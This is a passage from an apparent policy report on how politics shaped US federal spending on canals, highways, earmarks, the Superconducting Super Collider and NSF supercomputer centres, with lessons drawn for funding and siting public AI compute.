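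Neither ruling stopped the canal. Reavley would not make the Corps correct the ratios it had already given Congress, because courts do not review such figures once Congress has acted on them. He was also "extremely reluctant to interfere" with a project that Congress had supported for ten years and was 55 per cent complete.

The House came close to stopping the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. In 1980 it voted 216 to 196 against removing $200 million for the canal from the annual spending bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway (1980)* (1980). A similar attempt in 1981 failed by 208 to 198, according to the group's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway (1981)* (1981), and would have succeeded if six members had changed sides.

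By then the strongest argument for the canal was the money already spent. At a U.S. Senate (1980) hearing, a senator from Louisiana said that local interest should have led him to oppose the canal, since it would compete with the port of New Orleans. He supported it because the government had already invested almost a billion dollars.

This argument can justify finishing a project that Congress should never have started. Suppose a canal costs $100 million and will bring $90 million in benefits, but only when it is complete, so it is a bad investment at the outset. Once the government has spent $70 million, however, spending the remaining $30 million brings all $90 million of benefits, a ratio of three to one. In 1981 the Corps estimated the same ratio for the rest of the Tenn-Tom. Governments are right to ignore money they can't recover, but doing so gives a project's supporters a reason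 to start quickly and to reveal cost increases late.

The Corps was slow to tell Congress about the rising cost. In January 1975 it gave a figure of $815 million, although its regional office had estimated $1.16 billion the month before. Over the next six months its staff prepared estimates of $1.23 billion to $1.4 billion, while officials repeated the $815 million figure at three congressional hearings. GAO accepted that the January figure might have been defensible but said the Corps had ample opportunity to correct it afterwards.

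The Corps finished the canal in December 1984 at a cost of nearly $2 billion. Barges carried less than 5 million tons in almost two years, compared with more than 27 million forecast for the first full year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *But Pleasure Boaters Love It*. A Corps spokesman blamed weak markets for coal and grain, which were supposed to provide most of the traffic.

That explains the poor start better than the decades that followed. Reeves (2019), in *$2B waterway through Deep South yet to yield promised boom*, reports that traffic averaged 7.2 million tons a year over the previous decade, about a quarter of the forecast. If each ton saved shippers as much as the Corps had assumed, the savings would be about $29 million a year instead of $117 million. Even with all the other benefits the Corps expected, such as recreation, the total would be only about half the annual cost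 at the lower discount rate.

The canal's promoters now credit it with more than 24,000 jobs. But Reeves found that poverty rates have risen in most counties along the route, and an $8 million port at Epes, Alabama, stands unused. The canal may not have caused the increase in poverty, but it didn't bring the general prosperity its supporters had promised.

### Siting, sizing and timing

Politics clearly influenced siting, but only among places where engineers could build. Army engineers looked at the Tenn-Tom route in the 1870s and found it impractical. The route became cheaper to build in 1938, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, built a dam at its northern end. Whitten and Stennis could help this route win funding over other projects, but they could not have put a canal just anywhere in Mississippi.

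Regional totals can suggest favouritism, but they are hard to interpret. In the 1979 financial year, Alabama and Mississippi together received $214 million for federal water construction, more than 16 northeastern and midwestern states combined, according to Southern Exposure. Southerners also held the most important committee posts. However, one very large canal accounted for much of the two states' money, and the totals don't show how many good projects the other regions had to offer.

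Projects did not always follow the wishes of the local representative, either. Butler Derrick of South Carolina opposed the Richard B. Russell Dam in his own district, saying that it would create only 35 permanent jobs while threatening more than 400 in the timber industry. He supported President Carter's attempt to cancel the dam, but a compromise in the Senate saved it. Polls showed that Derrick's constituents were evenly divided over the dam, and they still re-elected him with 84 per cent of the vote.

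There is less evidence about project size, because the main statistical studies look at which projects received money. For the Tenn-Tom, the Corps made the most important decision about size. Congress had authorised a channel at least 170 feet wide. In 1951 the head of the Corps told a House committee that widening it to 300 feet would need a new law. But in 1967 the Secretary of the Army approved 300 feet on his own authority. He informed the relevant committees, which took no action.

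The engineers had an economic reason for the change. Larger groups of barges had become common on neighbouring rivers, and the Corps estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 1.24 for a 300-foot channel, compared with 1.10 for a 200-foot one. So legislators were not demanding a bigger canal than the engineers wanted. But the 300-foot canal led into an older waterway only 200 feet wide, which limited the traffic the new canal could carry. Removing the bottleneck would have cost another $960 million.

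The two states had little financial reason to object to the larger size. They were supposed to pay $170 million for roads, bridges and other local work, but Congress changed the highway law in 1976 and gave them $89.5 million towards that bill. That left them with about 4 per cent of the total cost. This fits the law of 1/n, although here the states' small share of the cost worked by removing local resistance to the Corps' plan.

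Politics is easiest to see in the canal's timing. Members of Congress from other regions and the railways held it up until the late 1960s, according to the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway Development Authority's *History*. President Johnson then budgeted money for its design. The authority, which promotes the canal, says President Nixon included the first $1 million for construction in his 1971 budget as part of his "Southern Strategy" for re-election. Nixon attended a ceremony in Mobile in May 1971 to mark the start of work, but the first lawsuit delayed construction until December 1972.

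The more favourable economic study of 1966 had also helped to revive the canal, so Nixon was not promoting a project that the Corps had rejected. But the study doesn't explain the timing of the construction money. The canal had been authorised for almost 25 years, and a president seeking southern votes had a good reason to start it before the 1972 election.

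## How far did politics decide federal spending on roads and rail?

Congress picked dams and canals one at a time, but it divides most highway money among the states by formula and leaves state transport departments to choose the roads. Legislators have also used earmarks, which assign money to named projects. States compete over their shares of the formula money, while earmarks let individual members claim credit for a particular bridge or junction.

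### Why every state gets a share

Drivers pay for federal highways mainly through fuel taxes, which go into the Highway Trust Fund that Congress created in 1956. About 90 per cent of the fund's highway money goes to states by formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). The federal government usually pays up to 80 per cent of a project's cost, or 90 per cent on the interstates.

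The formulas used to rely on measures of need such as population, road mileage and traffic. But when drivers in every state pay a tax, people are also likely to compare what each state pays in with what it gets back. The government began publishing these figures in its highway statistics for 1972. They showed that since 1957 Alaska had received $8.34 for every dollar its drivers paid, while North Carolina had received 52 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Donor-Donee State Issue in Highway Finance*.

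States that paid in more than they got back were called donor states, and the rest were called donee states. The donors, mostly in the South and Midwest, complained that they were paying for other regions' roads while their own populations grew quickly. The donees replied that north-eastern roads were older and more crowded, and that large, thinly populated western states could not afford their highways alone. They also argued that a national network serves people who are only passing through.

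Congress settled the argument by giving every state more money. In 1982 it guaranteed each state at least 85 per cent of what its drivers paid, and by 2008 the guarantee had reached 92 per cent. Funding this by cutting money for states that received more than their drivers paid would have lost votes, so Congress protected those states too. The 2005 highway law gave states several ways to qualify for extra money. In 2009, Texas needed $1.2 billion to reach the 92 per cent guarantee, according to the Eno Center's *How State Highway Funding Totals Are Calculated Under the FAST Act*. New York got $237 million because the law promised every state 21 per cent more than its average under the previous law. Alaska got $115 million to preserve its old share of the total.

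The Equity Bonus was the largest highway programme in the law, at $41 billion over five years. Its formula gave money to forty-eight states, an example of universalism. The money still built and repaired roads, but Congress distributed it to win agreement among states rather than according to where roads were worst.

Even which states were losing depended on how the comparison was made. From 2007 to 2009 Congress paid out more than the fund collected in highway taxes, so all 50 states got back more than they had paid. But when GAO compared each state's share of the taxes paid in with its share of the spending for 2005 to 2009, 28 states had received a smaller share than they contributed. In 2007 Arizona received $1.03 for each dollar it paid, but its share of the spending was only 86 per cent of its share of the taxes, so its politicians could describe the state as a winner or a loser.

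In 2012 Congress stopped updating the formula and froze each state's share. The Congressional Research Service found that the next highway law, passed in 2015, divided the money with no particular policy aim except keeping those shares stable. The frozen shares dated from 2009 and were based on 2007 data. The main exception was a guarantee that each state would get back at least 95 per cent of its fuel taxes, but through 2020 this guarantee had raised only Texas's share.

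The current law also preserves old shares, and Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026 while it negotiates a replacement. GAO asked transport officials, planners and other interested groups what a new formula might measure, and they supported 27 factors. Each would favour some states over others, which helps explain why Congress has found it easier to keep the old shares.

The AASHTO Journal's *House T&I Approves Transportation Reauthorization Bill* reports that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May 2026 to approve a new transportation bill worth about $580 billion. A new bridge programme in the bill would give every state $75 million, then divide the rest according to the size and condition of each state's bridges.

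Formulas like these make it hard for a president or a committee chair to send most of the road money to a favoured place, but they also make it hard to send more money where needs have grown. Congress could apply the same approach to AI compute by giving each state a budget for computer time, but it could not divide one large data centre among 50 states.

### How earmarks grew

Earmarks were fairly rare in highway bills of the 1980s. House leaders gave 76 members 100 local projects for the 1987 bill, according to Krol (2015), in *Political Incentives and Transportation Funding*. The House's 1998 bill had 1,653 projects worth $9.5 billion. The 2005 law had 5,173 "high priority projects" worth $14.8 billion, and other earmarks brought the total to about $22 billion. These counts cover slightly different things, but the differences are far too small to explain the growth.

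Many of these projects brought a state little or no extra money. The $14.8 billion counted towards the totals that the law guaranteed to each state, so a state with fewer projects could receive a larger Equity Bonus instead. The member of Congress gained credit for the road and the power to choose it. The remaining $7.2 billion came on top of the guarantees. The Eno Center notes that party leaders and senior committee members preferred these earmarks, which were also larger. Earmarks in one group averaged $61.6 million, compared with $2.9 million for a high priority project.

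The most notorious earmark in the 2005 law was for a bridge to Gravina Island in Alaska. The island had about 50 residents, but it had the airport for Ketchikan, a town of about 8,000 people on the other side of a narrow channel. A ferry already crossed the channel in a few minutes. The law provided $223 million towards the bridge, and Don Young, Alaska's only representative, chaired the House committee responsible for the bill.

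In October 2005 the Senate voted 82 to 15 against moving the money for an Alaskan bridge, which critics called the "Bridge to Nowhere", to a Louisiana bridge that Hurricane Katrina had damaged. A month later Congress dropped the requirement to build the Alaskan bridge but let the state keep the money for other transport projects. Governor Sarah Palin cancelled the bridge in 2007, when its estimated cost had reached almost $400 million.

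The airport gave the bridge a real purpose, but Young's position explains its place in the law better than the needs of Ketchikan's travellers. The earmark was much larger than usual, though, and the same money would have paid for more than 75 high priority projects of average size.

Members of Congress also used earmarks for computers. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans 2004) recounts that Ted Stevens, a senator from Alaska, obtained $25 million in the early 1990s for a supercomputer at the University of Alaska, as part of his plan to harness the energy behind the northern lights. One physicist said that collecting the energy would take an antenna stretching from Alaska to Japan, and that it would power only a microwave oven. This is a closer precedent for AI compute than any road, because a legislator decided where a publicly funded computer would go and the scientific case for it was weak.

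### What the 1998 vote revealed

In 1998 some House members tried to remove all 1,653 projects from the highway bill, but lost the vote 337 to 79. Knight used this vote to test whether representatives weigh what their districts gain against what those districts pay.

As in the ten-district example, representatives in Knight's model vote yes if their district's projects are worth more to the district than its share of the total cost. This rule applies whether a narrow majority has taken most of the projects or every member has asked for one, so Knight did not need to know how the committee had bargained.

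The vote suited the test because it concerned little besides the projects. If the amendment had passed, the projects would probably have received nothing, since the Senate's bill had no earmarks and President Clinton opposed them. It also helped that the money came from fuel taxes, which made it possible to estimate who was paying.

The average district whose representative voted to keep the projects was due to receive $21.0 million and pay $17.9 million, while the average district on the losing side was due to receive $5.7 million and pay $18.8 million. After accounting for differences such as commuting times and local industry, Knight found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much districts typically differ) in local spending raised the chance of a vote for the projects by 16 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in the tax burden lowered it by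 7 points.

The effect of local spending appeared in every version of the analysis. The tax effect is less certain. Knight had to estimate the fuel taxes paid in each district from state figures, and the tax effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared districts within the same state, or when he accounted for the representative's party along with the district's characteristics.

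Other things mattered too. Republicans were less likely to support the projects, and every member of the transportation committee voted for them. Knight's main model predicts 87 per cent of the votes correctly, but guessing that everyone would vote to keep the projects gets 81 per cent right. Some members whose districts did badly may also have supported the committee in the hope of a project next time.

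### How much was wasted?

Knight used the votes to estimate how much each district valued its projects, and from this he calculated that $5.0 billion would have been worth spending, compared with the $7.5 billion actually spent. The $7.5 billion is lower than the $9.5 billion in the bill partly because he adjusted for inflation and left out projects he could not assign to a single district.

Nearly three-quarters of the net overspending was in districts represented on the transportation committee, which made up about a sixth of the total. These 72 districts received an average of $38.5 million each, when about $12.5 million would have been efficient. The other 344 districts received $13.9 million on average, only $2 million more than the efficient amount.

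This is a much larger committee effect than researchers found for water projects or federal spending in general. One likely reason is that Knight looked only at projects the committee itself had put in the bill. A committee seat may matter much more when members write the list of projects than when an agency or a formula divides the money.

Knight estimates the total economic loss over the six-year programme at $7.2 billion, or 96 cents for every dollar spent. Krol incorrectly describes this as an annual loss. Robert Inman's 1988 estimate for federal grants was much lower, at 17 cents per dollar.

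Knight's averages imply that about three-quarters of the loss he estimated arose in districts that received too little funding and so missed out on projects worth more than they cost. The loss from overspending was about $1.7 billion, or 23 cents per dollar, fairly close to Inman's estimate.

The loss from underspending is also the less reliable part of the estimate. Knight estimates that doubling the money spent in a district raises the benefit by only about 10 per cent, so nearly all the value comes from the first few dollars. A district with no project therefore appears to lose a great deal, but much of that loss would disappear if its state or local government paid for the road instead, as Knight acknowledges may have happened. The evidence that committee members took too much is stronger than the evidence that the programme wasted almost all its money.

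### Keeping a train running

Knight warns that his results may not apply to national networks such as the interstates or Amtrak, the government-backed passenger railway, because more of their benefits go to people outside the district. But a network that crosses many states gives many legislators a reason to protect it, even where few people use it.

Amtrak's Cardinal runs between New York and Chicago by way of West Virginia, covering about 1,150 miles in each direction three days a week. Amtrak's more direct train between the two cities, the Lake Shore Limited, covers about 960 miles and runs daily. Amtrak dropped the Cardinal in 1981, but Robert Byrd of West Virginia, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, persuaded Congress to bring it back within months. In 2019 it carried about 109,000 passengers, less than a third as many as the Lake Shore Limited.

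Few people take the Cardinal all the way from New York to Chicago, so its long route matters less than it might seem. It serves Appalachian towns that have no other passenger train. A government could reasonably subsidise such a service, but here Amtrak had decided that the train was not worth running, and a powerful senator overruled it. Amtrak valued his support for its budget because it also had to pay for busier trains elsewhere.

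New rail lines raise a different problem, because governments approve them based on forecasts. In two international studies cited by Krol, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail projects cost an average of 45 per cent more than planned, compared with 20 per cent for roads. New rail lines attracted only about half the expected traffic, while new roads carried slightly more than expected. Krol concludes that promoters deliberately misled the public. Some probably did, but governments also tend to choose the projects with the most favourable forecasts, which would produce disappointing results even if every forecaster were honest.

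### Can local projects buy better laws?

Evans offers the best defence of this kind of spending. She argues that congressional leaders use local projects to win votes for laws that affect the whole country. Her opening example is the tax reform of 1986, which closed many loopholes. To get it through his committee, Dan Rostenkowski, a representative from Chicago, gave members special tax breaks for stadiums, car parks and other projects in their districts. He gave none to members who planned to vote against the bill.

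The same reasoning can justify wasteful road projects. Suppose a law spends $92 billion on roads worth $100 billion, and another $8 billion on local projects worth only $4 billion. The country still gains $4 billion overall. The local projects were justified if the law could not have passed without them, but they wasted $4 billion if it would have passed anyway.

The proportions in this example are close to the real ones. Earmarks made up just over 8 per cent of the money in the 2005 law, according to *Institutional earmarks* (McLaughlin, 2023). They have been a smaller part of recent budgets. The House's 2026 spending bill had $1.5 billion for highway earmarks, alongside $62.7 billion from the trust fund, according to the AASHTO Journal's *House Passes FY 2026 THUD Bill Within Minibus Package*.

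Some evidence also suggests that projects win votes in Congress. Evans found that members who received one were more likely to support the 1987 highway bill, which faced opposition because the interstate system was nearly complete. McLaughlin cites Frances Lee's similar finding that earmarks were critical to passing the 1998 bill in the House. Knight's results are weaker support for Evans because he studied a vote on the projects themselves. A member could want to keep a local bridge without being more willing to support the rest of the law.

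It is harder to show that the projects changed the outcome. Leaders may use projects to reward members who already support them, which would produce the same link between projects and votes. They also hand out far more projects than they need for a majority. The House passed the final 2005 law by 412 votes to 8. Evans calls a law "general interest" if it affects the whole country or a large part of it, even if its costs exceed its benefits, so she does not assume that these laws are good.

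The country would also probably keep a road programme if a highway bill failed. All five long-term highway laws that Congress passed between 1991 and 2015 expired before it had agreed on a replacement, and each time it extended the old programme. The projects therefore helped to pass a law sooner, or to pass a larger one, which is worth less than saving the whole programme.

Congress passed new highway laws in 2012 and 2015 without adding earmarks, which it had banned by then. This suggests it could find a majority without new local projects. But it did so by preserving each state's 2009 share of the money, which included the 2005 earmarks, so states kept receiving money for projects that Congress had meant to fund only until 2009.

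McLaughlin compared what states received with what an up-to-date version of the 2005 formula would have given them. Between 2010 and 2020, states with more earmarks gained increasingly relative to that benchmark. For a state of average size, getting 17 per cent of its 2009 highway money from earmarks instead of 9 per cent was associated with about $26 million more in 2020. He could not rule out every other explanation, but he found no such pattern from 2005 to 2009, when Congress was still updating the formula.

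## What happened when the prize was one large research facility?

Congress could give nearly every member a road because it had thousands to hand out, but it had only one Superconducting Super Collider. The machine would have smashed protons together in a 53-mile underground ring so that physicists could study the resulting particles. The ring had to be built in one place, so the collider is a closer comparison than roads or levees for a large AI training cluster, if training needs a single site. President Reagan approved the project in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion.

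### Twenty-five states compete

The Department of Energy invited bids that April. It received 43 (GAO, *Determination of the Best Qualified Sites for DOE's Super Collider*, 1989) from 25 states (Westfall, *The site contest for Fermilab*).

Some states wanted to offer money as well as land. In May the Senate voted to stop them, with senators from small states in favor and those from Texas and Illinois against (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Votes to End Bidding War for $4.4-Billion Nuclear Project*). Phil Gramm of Texas argued that a state's willingness to pay was the best sign of local support. A law passed in July barred the department from spending money to assess such offers, but Texas still promised $1 billion.

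The department rejected seven bids that failed its basic requirements and sent the other 36 to a committee of the National Academies of Sciences and Engineering. It wanted the committee's expertise and wanted to avoid any appearance of political manipulation. After New York withdrew one bid, the committee's 21 members judged the remaining 35, looking first at geology and then at housing, schools and airports. Cost made little difference, because every estimate for building and running the machine fell within 3.3 per cent of the average.

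The committee chose eight sites, in Arizona, Colorado, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. GAO found no sign that members had favoured their own regions. Six members came from California, but neither of the state's proposed sites made the list.

New York then withdrew its remaining site because local people opposed the project. Department staff visited the other seven, and on 10 November 1988 the department chose Waxahachie, a small town south of Dallas. George Bush, who called Texas home, had won the presidential election that week. Losing states from Arizona to North Carolina protested that the result was fixed, according to Texas Monthly.

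Senators from four of those states asked GAO to investigate. Milans (1989), in *Site Selection Process for the Department of Energy's Super Collider*, told Congress that GAO's limited analysis gave no reason to question the choice. The one apparent inconsistency her team found favored Illinois rather than Texas. The department had rated Illinois outstanding for geology but estimated that its underground construction would be the second most expensive.

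The administration could still have picked Texas for political reasons and ended up with a good site, because all seven finalists had passed the committee's test. The screening limited how much harm a political choice could do.

### How the House changed its mind

Choosing Texas left 24 states with no chance of hosting the machine. In the ten-district example, a single facility loses by nine votes to one for the same reason. If the chance to host were the only reason to support the project, support should have collapsed soon after November 1988.

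| House vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989, first construction money | 330 | 93 | 78% |
| May 1990, authorising the project | 309 | 109 | 74% |
| June 1992, ending its funding | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| June 1993, ending its funding | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| October 1993, ending the project | 143 | 282 | 34% |

Congress had funded only research and development before Texas was chosen, so there was no earlier vote on construction. But in the first vote in the table, seven months after the choice, more than three-quarters of the House still backed the collider (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 108*). Most of the fall in support came between 1990 and 1992.

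The early votes were also cheap. In 1989 members were voting on $110 million to start construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider*. By 1992 the president was asking for $650 million for a single year. Members from losing states may have been willing to support a small payment while local firms and universities could still hope for contracts.

The estimated total cost had also risen. The department put it at $5.3 billion in 1987, after allowing for inflation, and at $8.25 billion in January 1991. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993) reported that the total would be more than $11 billion. About $1.2 billion of the latest increase was for items that the department had left out, such as part of the cost of the detectors. At least another $1.6 billion came from President Clinton's plan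 to spend less each year and finish three years later, because the project would have to keep paying its overheads while prices rose. The collider's laboratory calculated that with $550 million a year of federal money, the project would never be finished.

Poor management made matters worse. The contractor did not produce its first monthly report from the required cost-control system until December 1992, and the figures were unreliable. The department had also counted on $1.7 billion from other countries but had received only about $15 million by the end of 1992. Congress was partly to blame for the shortfall. The bill in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 453* required the department to get at least a fifth of the cost from abroad but imposed "Buy American" rules on major components, because members wanted foreign money without giving up domestic jobs.

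The historian Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. Congress had long paid for particle physics partly because physicists had built the atomic bomb and might discover something else of military value. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the collider had to compete with other domestic spending. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding it if the country still faced a rival superpower and the project improved national security.

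The timing fits this explanation, but also fits others. Between the votes of May 1990 and June 1992, the Soviet Union broke up, the collider's official cost rose to $8.25 billion, the economy went into recession and Congress capped its discretionary spending. Under the cap, money for the collider was more likely to come at the expense of other research, and several eminent physicists testified against the project.

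Some supporters blamed the new members elected in 1992 to cut spending. *Looking Back* (1993), from the physics news service FYI, reports that 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted in October 1993 opposed the collider. But Kevles points out that longer-serving members also rejected it, by 200 votes to 111.

### Did the losing states kill it?

The names in FYI's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) allow a comparison of states in the final vote. The collider received 27 of Texas's 29 votes and six of Louisiana's seven. All seven members from Alabama supported it, including Tom Bevill, a supporter of the Tenn-Tom whose subcommittee funded the collider.

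The six states that had reached the final round and lost gave the collider only eight of their 66 votes, or 12 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in the rest of the country. Losing the contest seems to have mattered as well as region. *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (Riordan, 2017) describes the split as northern industrial states against the South, which fits the hostility of Illinois and Michigan. But the other four losing finalists, Arizona, Colorado, North Carolina and Tennessee, together gave the collider just five of their 32 votes. The final vote can't show when the members from these states turned against the project.

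Their opposition did not decide the result. If the six states had supported the collider at the same rate as the rest of the country, it would have gained about 12 votes and still lost by more than 100.

A broader and more convincing version of the argument is that few members of Congress outside Texas had enough at stake locally to defend the collider as its cost rose. The collider's managers tried to change this by spreading contracts across almost every state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees OK Restoring Funds to Super Collider* (1992). Much of that money went to research in small amounts, while the large manufacturing and construction contracts went mainly to Texas, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York.

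Even those contracts won few votes. Members from the four states other than Texas cast 27 of their 111 votes for the collider, or 24 per cent, which is below the national average. State totals may hide some effect, since a factory matters most to the member whose district contains it. A large contract did win over one important senator. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana had opposed the collider until General Dynamics planned to make its magnets at a factory in his state. He chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded it, and helped rescue it there in 1992 and again in September 1993.

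The space station had also lost much of its Cold War purpose and had cost problems, yet Congress kept it. FYI suggests this was because the station supported far more jobs in more places. So the choice of Texas left the collider with too few defenders when the price went up, though it probably did not cause the collapse by itself.

### Why some failing projects last longer

Congress cancelled the collider after more than $2 billion had been spent, including money from Texas, and workers had dug about 15 miles of tunnel. A year earlier, GAO had told Congress in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* that funding was more likely to continue as construction advanced, even if costs rose and foreign partners didn't pay.

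That prediction was reasonable after the Tenn-Tom, but the canal was more than half finished when a judge declined to stop it. In mid-1993, over 80 per cent of the collider remained to be built, and finishing it would have cost roughly another $9 billion. The money already spent was therefore a much weaker argument for continuing.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied how government technology programmes begin and why they continue. They examined six programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, solar cells, synthetic fuels made from coal, and the Clinch River breeder reactor, a nuclear plant meant to produce more fuel than it used.

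The Clinch River reactor shows how a government can keep pursuing a project after the reasons for it have gone. Its planners in the 1960s expected electricity demand to grow rapidly, uranium to run short and the nuclear industry to boom. By 1975 it was clear that none of this was still true, as Cohen told the Los Angeles Times in *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years while its estimated cost grew. To pay for it, officials cut breeder reactor research that might have been useful later.

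That choice makes little economic sense but is easier to understand politically. A large construction project gives contractors and their workers a reason to lobby and legislators something to show voters. Research is usually spread among many small teams, so each legislator loses little when it is cut. The danger is greatest when a programme moves from research to construction before anyone knows whether the technology will be worth using.

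The collider had a construction site and thousands of contracts too, but they did not protect it for long. Contracts can delay a cancellation but not prevent it, and they seem to protect a project best when enough legislators would lose something substantial if it were cancelled.

### Four supercomputer centres instead of one

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, faced a similar choice over supercomputers in the early 1980s. Few academics could use one unless they knew someone at a military laboratory or could pay up to $2,000 an hour. The NSF planned a competition for one national centre and asked Congress for $20 million. After scientists lobbied Congress, which was worried about Japanese competition, the first year's budget doubled to $40 million and the NSF announced four centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer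 Network Gives U.S. a Chance to Catch Up* (1985).

Twenty-two university teams competed (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The NSF chose Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego, and added a fifth centre in Pittsburgh the following year. The directors of the Illinois and Cornell centres had both lobbied for the programme, which may have helped their bids, but they were also among the scientists who had thought hardest about what such a centre should do.

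Going from one centre to four was not necessarily wasteful. An earlier NSF report had estimated that meeting the need would take at least $100 million. The centres also served far more places than the four that housed them. San Diego's partners included universities in Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin, according to Physics Today, and researchers could connect to the machines over a network. Other scientists judged requests for computer time through peer review.

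Congress did not always leave such choices to scientists. Physics Today reported that, in the year the centres began, Senator William Proxmire tried to remove a $12 million earmark for Syracuse University from a spending bill because the money had bypassed merit review.

The NSF's later decisions are better evidence that review worked. It refused Princeton's request for $70 million over five years, despite protests from the centre's supporters, as Anderson describes in *NSF Supercomputer Program Looks Beyond Princeton Recall*. It then held a new competition for the whole programme. Two of the six proposals in the final round won, and the NSF said it would phase out its funding for Cornell and Pittsburgh (NSF, 1997). Within about 12 years it had therefore decided to drop three of its five centres, even though lobbying had helped to increase the number of sites.

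### One large compute site or several smaller ones

These cases suggest that a legislature might agree to fund one very large AI cluster even after it knew which state would get it. If the cost rose, keeping the funding in later budgets would be harder than winning it at first. A cluster has some advantages over the collider. It takes much less time to build, so it would face fewer annual votes, and its first chips could start work while builders finished the rest. Its supporters could also make a direct case about national security, which the collider's supporters could not.

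An AI cluster would have fewer local defenders than the collider. The department expected the collider to have about 2,500 permanent employees, while the Paducah data centre campus would cost many times as much and have about 600. Most of the money for a cluster would go to chip makers, so its managers would find it hard to spread large contracts around the country. If its budget came under pressure, legislators might well cut the number of chips instead of cancelling it, because a smaller cluster would still work, unlike a partly built collider ring.

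None of this applies with the same force to a campus on leased federal land, where Congress has no annual payment to refuse.

A network of smaller public sites would be easier to defend in a legislature, and the NSF's experience suggests that an agency could close the weaker ones later. It would suit university researchers well, because they mostly need a share of a machine and can use it from anywhere. But lobbying could add sites faster than the work required. Four centres made sense for thousands of scientists running separate calculations, but they would be a poor substitute for one large machine for a single training run that needed all the chips together.

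## Did economic tests, cost sharing and outside review restrain spending?

Cancelling a project halfway, as Congress did with the collider, wastes most of the money already spent. It is cheaper to stop a bad project, or shrink an oversized one, before work begins. Congress has tried to do this by requiring agencies to show that projects are worth their cost, having outside experts check the analysis, and making the places that benefit pay part of the cost. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from the Army Corps of Engineers' water projects.

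### Benefit-cost tests

The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to compare the benefits and costs of planned projects. Congress funds only projects whose benefits exceed their costs, according to the National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001). The council is part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

A rule like this can block a worthless project, but it does little to limit project size. In the ten-district example, the host's oversized $190 million facility has a ratio of 1.05, so it passes the test, even though a $100 million facility would produce more than five times the net gain. Later federal guidelines, the Principles and Guidelines, addressed this by having planners identify the alternative with the largest net benefits for the national economy. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) issued the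 current version, a rule for evaluating proposed water investments, after Congress asked for one in 2020. The rule took effect in January 2025.

The result of a cost-benefit test still depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those benefits are worth $129 million today, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29. At 7 per cent, they are worth only $69 million, a ratio of 0.69. The lower rate gives much more weight to the distant future. A dollar of benefit in the fiftieth year is worth 23 cents today at 3 per cent, but only 3 cents at 7 per cent. This dam passes at any rate below about 4.4 per cent, so whoever sets the rate can decide the result. The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway also passed only at a low rate.

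This trick would work less well for AI compute, because chips go out of date quickly. If a machine is useful for five years, its benefits are worth only about 12 per cent more at the lower rate than at the higher one, compared with 86 per cent more for the dam. The forecast of how much work the machine will do matters far more than the choice of rate.

Forecasts for public projects tend to err in ways that favour building them. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 projects in 104 countries. Roads cost an average of 24 per cent more than planned and dams 85 per cent more. Forecasts of benefits were about right for roads, bridges and power plants, but rail lines attracted 34 per cent fewer passengers than expected. The forecasts did not improve over the 86 years of data.

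They conclude that a typical forecast benefit-cost ratio is 50 to 200 per cent too high, depending on the kind of project. That range looks too high for roads, where a 24 per cent cost overrun would make the ratio only about a quarter too high if benefits matched the forecast. The problem is serious for dams. After an 85 per cent overrun, a dam with a forecast ratio of 1.5 would return 81 cents per dollar spent, even if it delivered all its forecast benefits.

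Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits, and benefits were usually measured in the first year of use, when some projects are still attracting customers. Some of the shortfall may also come from governments choosing the projects with the best forecasts. But agencies often keep quiet about their failures, so the true record may be worse.

Officials can also ignore the analysis. Krol describes a study of TIGER, a transport grant programme in the 2009 stimulus package. Department of Transportation staff rated how likely each project's benefits were to exceed its costs, and the department was supposed to choose mainly on that basis. Anthony Homan and two colleagues examined 154 applications, 51 of which won grants, and found that neither this rating nor the quality of the analysis helped to predict the winners. Krol suspects that politics influenced the choices, but the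 department may instead have had other aims, such as spreading grants among states.

The test seems to have worked better at the Corps, where Hird found that it improved the choice of projects. One likely reason is that the Corps rarely recommends a project with a benefit-cost ratio below one, while the leaders of the Department of Transportation could fund projects despite poor ratings. But a firm threshold also gives an agency a strong reason to make sure its projects pass.

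### The Upper Mississippi locks

In 1988 the Corps began studying whether to lengthen several locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, where barges carrying grain for export were queuing. The study took more than a decade and cost about $50 million. A team led by Donald Sweeney, the economist who managed the study's technical work, concluded that the project would cost more than it was worth. Senior officials pushed ahead, and Sweeney lost his place on the study. In February 2000 he told the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, that officials had pressed staff to alter the figures.

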